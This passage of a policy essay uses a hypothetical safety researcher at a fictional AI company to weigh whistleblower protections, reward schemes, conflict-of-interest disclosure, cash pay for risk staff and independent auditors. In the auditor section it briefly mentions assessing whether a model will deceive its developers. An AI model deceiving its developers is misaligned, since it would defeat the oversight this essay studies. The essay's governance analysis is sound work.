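In California, the researcher could safely give the results to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic. If she gave the same document to a journalist, Halden could dismiss her, keep her unvested shares and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Some US laws would let her talk to the press, but only about other kinds of facts. The laws that cover facts like these let her tell only officials or her own managers.

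Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. They consider this limit sensible because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee give valuable secrets to competitors. The bill would probably also not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

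A report to officials can still be useful. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. An official who believed Petra might therefore find a way to act even if the release was lawful. But the official might disagree with her, lack the expertise to judge, or have no power to intervene. Customers and voters would then never learn about the three runs, and outside scientists could not check them.

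In London, Petra would have a better case. She could report the runs to Halden's managers first, wait for them to reject her concerns, and then go to the newspaper without taking any payment. A tribunal would weigh the seriousness of the danger against her breach of confidence. She would probably do better if she described the result but left out anything that could help someone copy the behaviour. But if she lost, she would have no job, no unvested shares and no protection from a claim for breach of contract.

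Extending the British or European approach to American researchers would give the public more information but also lead to more leaks, some of them dangerous. Requiring researchers to report to officials first, and to leave out details that would help an attacker, would reduce that risk but not remove it, because a frightened researcher may misjudge which details are dangerous.

### Company rules on speech

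Halden could publish its exit agreement on its careers page without waiting for a law. Recruits would then know what they would have to sign on leaving, and could ask for more pay or go elsewhere. Outsiders would know how much weight to give a former employee's silence. Publishing the agreement would cost almost nothing, but it might embarrass the company and would not soften any harsh terms.

A company that has stopped using non-disparagement agreements could send a signed waiver to everyone still bound by an old one. People who have only an executive's assurance or a press statement must guess whether the company will change its mind, but a signed waiver gives them something to show a judge. The company would lose a way to stop malicious remarks, though it could still sue over false ones that damaged its reputation. Confidentiality agreements would stay in place, so Petra still could not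 publish the three runs.

An independent reporting channel could help researchers raise concerns. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to let risk staff report anonymously inside the company, to give the person who reported monthly updates, and to brief directors every quarter. But anonymity offers little protection if only three people saw the test, and the directors may own more shares than anyone else. A better recipient would own no shares and have the right to see internal records and contact a regulator without the company's approval. However, more people would then know dangerous secrets, and the recipient would need enough expertise to recognise false alarms.

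Halden could also let staff say publicly that they had filed a serious safety report, without describing it. Investors and regulators would then know to ask questions. But a vague alarm might lower the share price more than the facts justify, and Halden could answer it fully only by revealing the confidential details.

### A whistleblower office that pays

Protection from retaliation at best leaves an employee no worse off for reporting. Beri and Baker propose going further, with a government office for the AI industry that would receive and investigate reports, protect whistleblowers, and pay them a share of any penalty. As evidence, they use 30 cases of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, recording 58 details for each.

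Between 57% and 67% of these 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage. Money was part of the motive in 27% of cases, although only four people had used a formal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker infer that rewards could matter more if they were widely available. The cases can't show this, because they include nobody who kept quiet for lack of a reward. A review of experiments cited by Beri and Baker provides better support. It found that people were more likely to report wrongdoing when they could earn money by doing so, but it found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

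The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information produces. Bullock and Arnold report that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, an average of about $5 million, though a few very large awards may account for much of that. Payments on this scale could rival an AI researcher's equity. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need a larger share because they may be giving up very well-paid careers.

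The size of the penalty affects a whistleblower's reward as much as the percentage does. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward for exposing one violation could not exceed $300,000. Suppose Petra thinks reporting Halden carries a 50% chance of losing her $1.2 million in unvested shares and a 20% chance of leading to a penalty. At a 30% reward, the penalty would have to be $10 million to offset her expected loss in shares. If the release was lawful, there would be no penalty, so the office would pay her nothing for the warning she most wants to give. It could still advise her on whether she had grounds for a protected disclosure, and Beri and Baker also recommend offering such advice.

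Rewards would also attract many worthless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say only 30 to 50 staff sift these tips, or at least 500 each per year. An AI office would need staff who understand model evaluations, whom AI companies pay far more than governments do. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely succeed, but an understaffed office might also miss the true ones.

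A badly designed reward can create new conflicts of interest. Beri and Baker point out that if rewards exceeded penalties, an employee and her company could break the law together, pay the penalty and share the profit. An employee might also delay reporting a violation she expected to grow, to earn a larger reward. Beri and Baker suggest that people who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not need the full reward. Officials could apply that reasoning to Petra because Halden pays her to find dangers, but her pay and shares don't increase when she finds one.

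### Declaring an interest

None of these measures would help Petra judge the three runs better. The easiest remedy for biased judgment is to require her to declare her shares when she signs a risk report, so that readers can take them into account. Scientific journals have long required similar declarations.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who could examine it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average, while those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20. When the experimenters told people about this conflict, the advisers' average suggestion rose to about $24. People discounted the advice after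 learning of the conflict, but not by enough, so they made worse estimates than those who weren't told about it.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted, and also felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. A researcher who has declared her Halden shares may likewise feel that she has dealt with the conflict and stop checking how it affects her reasoning. Her readers would need to know how far to adjust her estimate, and they can't work that out from the size of her shareholding.

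*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from somebody else. Readers of a published risk report don't have to face its authors, so this should affect them less than it would affect a manager hearing the advice in person. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it if they had to disclose it.

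Disclosure may therefore work best when staff can get rid of the financial interest they would otherwise have to declare. Staff at private companies often can't, but Halden could let its risk staff exchange their shares, vested or not, for cash. It should also declare the combined holdings of a report's authors and reviewers rather than naming individuals, which would protect their privacy and give readers almost as much information.

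### Paying risk staff in cash

Halden could go further and bar anyone who signs off on a model's safety from holding shares in the company. Similarly, US auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and federal officials generally may not take part in decisions that would affect their own investments.

Replacing Petra's equity would cost Halden $600,000 a year, or $30 million for 50 people in similar jobs, which is 0.05% of the company's $60 billion valuation. Recruitment would be harder than finding the money. If the valuation tripled, a colleague with a $2.4 million grant would end up with $7.2 million, while Petra would have $2.4 million in cash. Some of the best researchers would choose to build models instead. Halden could pay risk staff a premium, but it might still attract people who expect AI companies to do badly and who could be biased towards finding danger.

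Divestment can also be expensive for staff who already own shares. The federal government lets officials postpone capital gains tax when it makes them sell investments to avoid a conflict, but employees of an AI company would have to pay the tax when they sold. Halden could limit the rule to new recruits, but that would exempt the early employees who own the most.

Cash pay would probably remove only part of the bias, since even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their own clients when valuing a company. Petra would still depend on Halden for her salary. A contract that guaranteed two years' pay after any dismissal would reduce that dependence, but it would also make poor reviewers harder to remove.

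If Petra's team owns no shares but a founder with billions of dollars in stock can overrule it, divestment has protected the team's advice but not the final decision. Halden could give a director without shares the power to delay a release. That director might be too cautious, since she would get the blame for a disaster but wouldn't profit from a successful product.

### Making staff wait to sell

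A company can instead make risk staff wait longer to sell their shares, so that they still own them when the consequences of a release become clear. Suppose Petra has 20,000 vested shares worth $1.2 million, and publishing the three runs would cut the share price by 2%, costing her $24,000. If she says nothing and can sell soon after the release, she may avoid any later fall in the price. Insider-trading law forbids her to sell because of important secret information, but it might not cover a vague doubt.

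If she must wait three years, and the problem has a 30% chance of becoming public in that time and halving the price, silence costs her $180,000 on average, so she would do better to speak now. If the chance is only 1%, silence costs her $6,000 on average, and she still gains by saying nothing. In this example, the delay makes speaking the better financial choice only if the chance of discovery is above 4%.

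A delay therefore works better for faults that customers will soon notice than for a small risk of catastrophe. It also keeps people financially dependent on the valuation for longer, including former employees who might otherwise sell their shares and speak freely. A company can't apply both a delay and full divestment to the same people, so it has to decide whether it wants them to care about the long-term share price or not to care about the share price at all.

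### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers have neither shares in the company nor an employee's loyalty to it. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours, which would protect such reviewers from lawsuits for examining a model in good faith. Governments have begun to require outside review. Illinois has passed a law requiring AI companies to have audits, and the White House's AI task force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for leading developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

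An auditor hired by a company also has a financial interest, because it wants to be hired again. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock warns that the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. The Great American AI Act would have let a federal agency license auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke their licences.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such rules can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants then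 polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging whether a model will deceive its developers, so rechecking would catch fewer errors in AI. But a government could copy the central fund and random assignment at little cost.

Finding auditors who are both competent and independent is a bigger difficulty. Many people who know enough to assess an advanced model have worked for an AI company and may still own its shares, or hope to work for one later. Excluding them all might leave too few competent reviewers, and requiring them to sell their shares would not remove the influence of their friendships and career plans. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would have no client to please, but the government would have to recruit them on public salaries, and they might face political pressure to approve or block a particular company's model.

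Each outside reviewer also needs access to secrets, which increases the risk of a leak or theft. Halden could restrict reviewers to its own secure computers and keep the riskiest details out of their reports. But if it could also decide which findings they published, readers would again have to trust the shareholders who made that choice.
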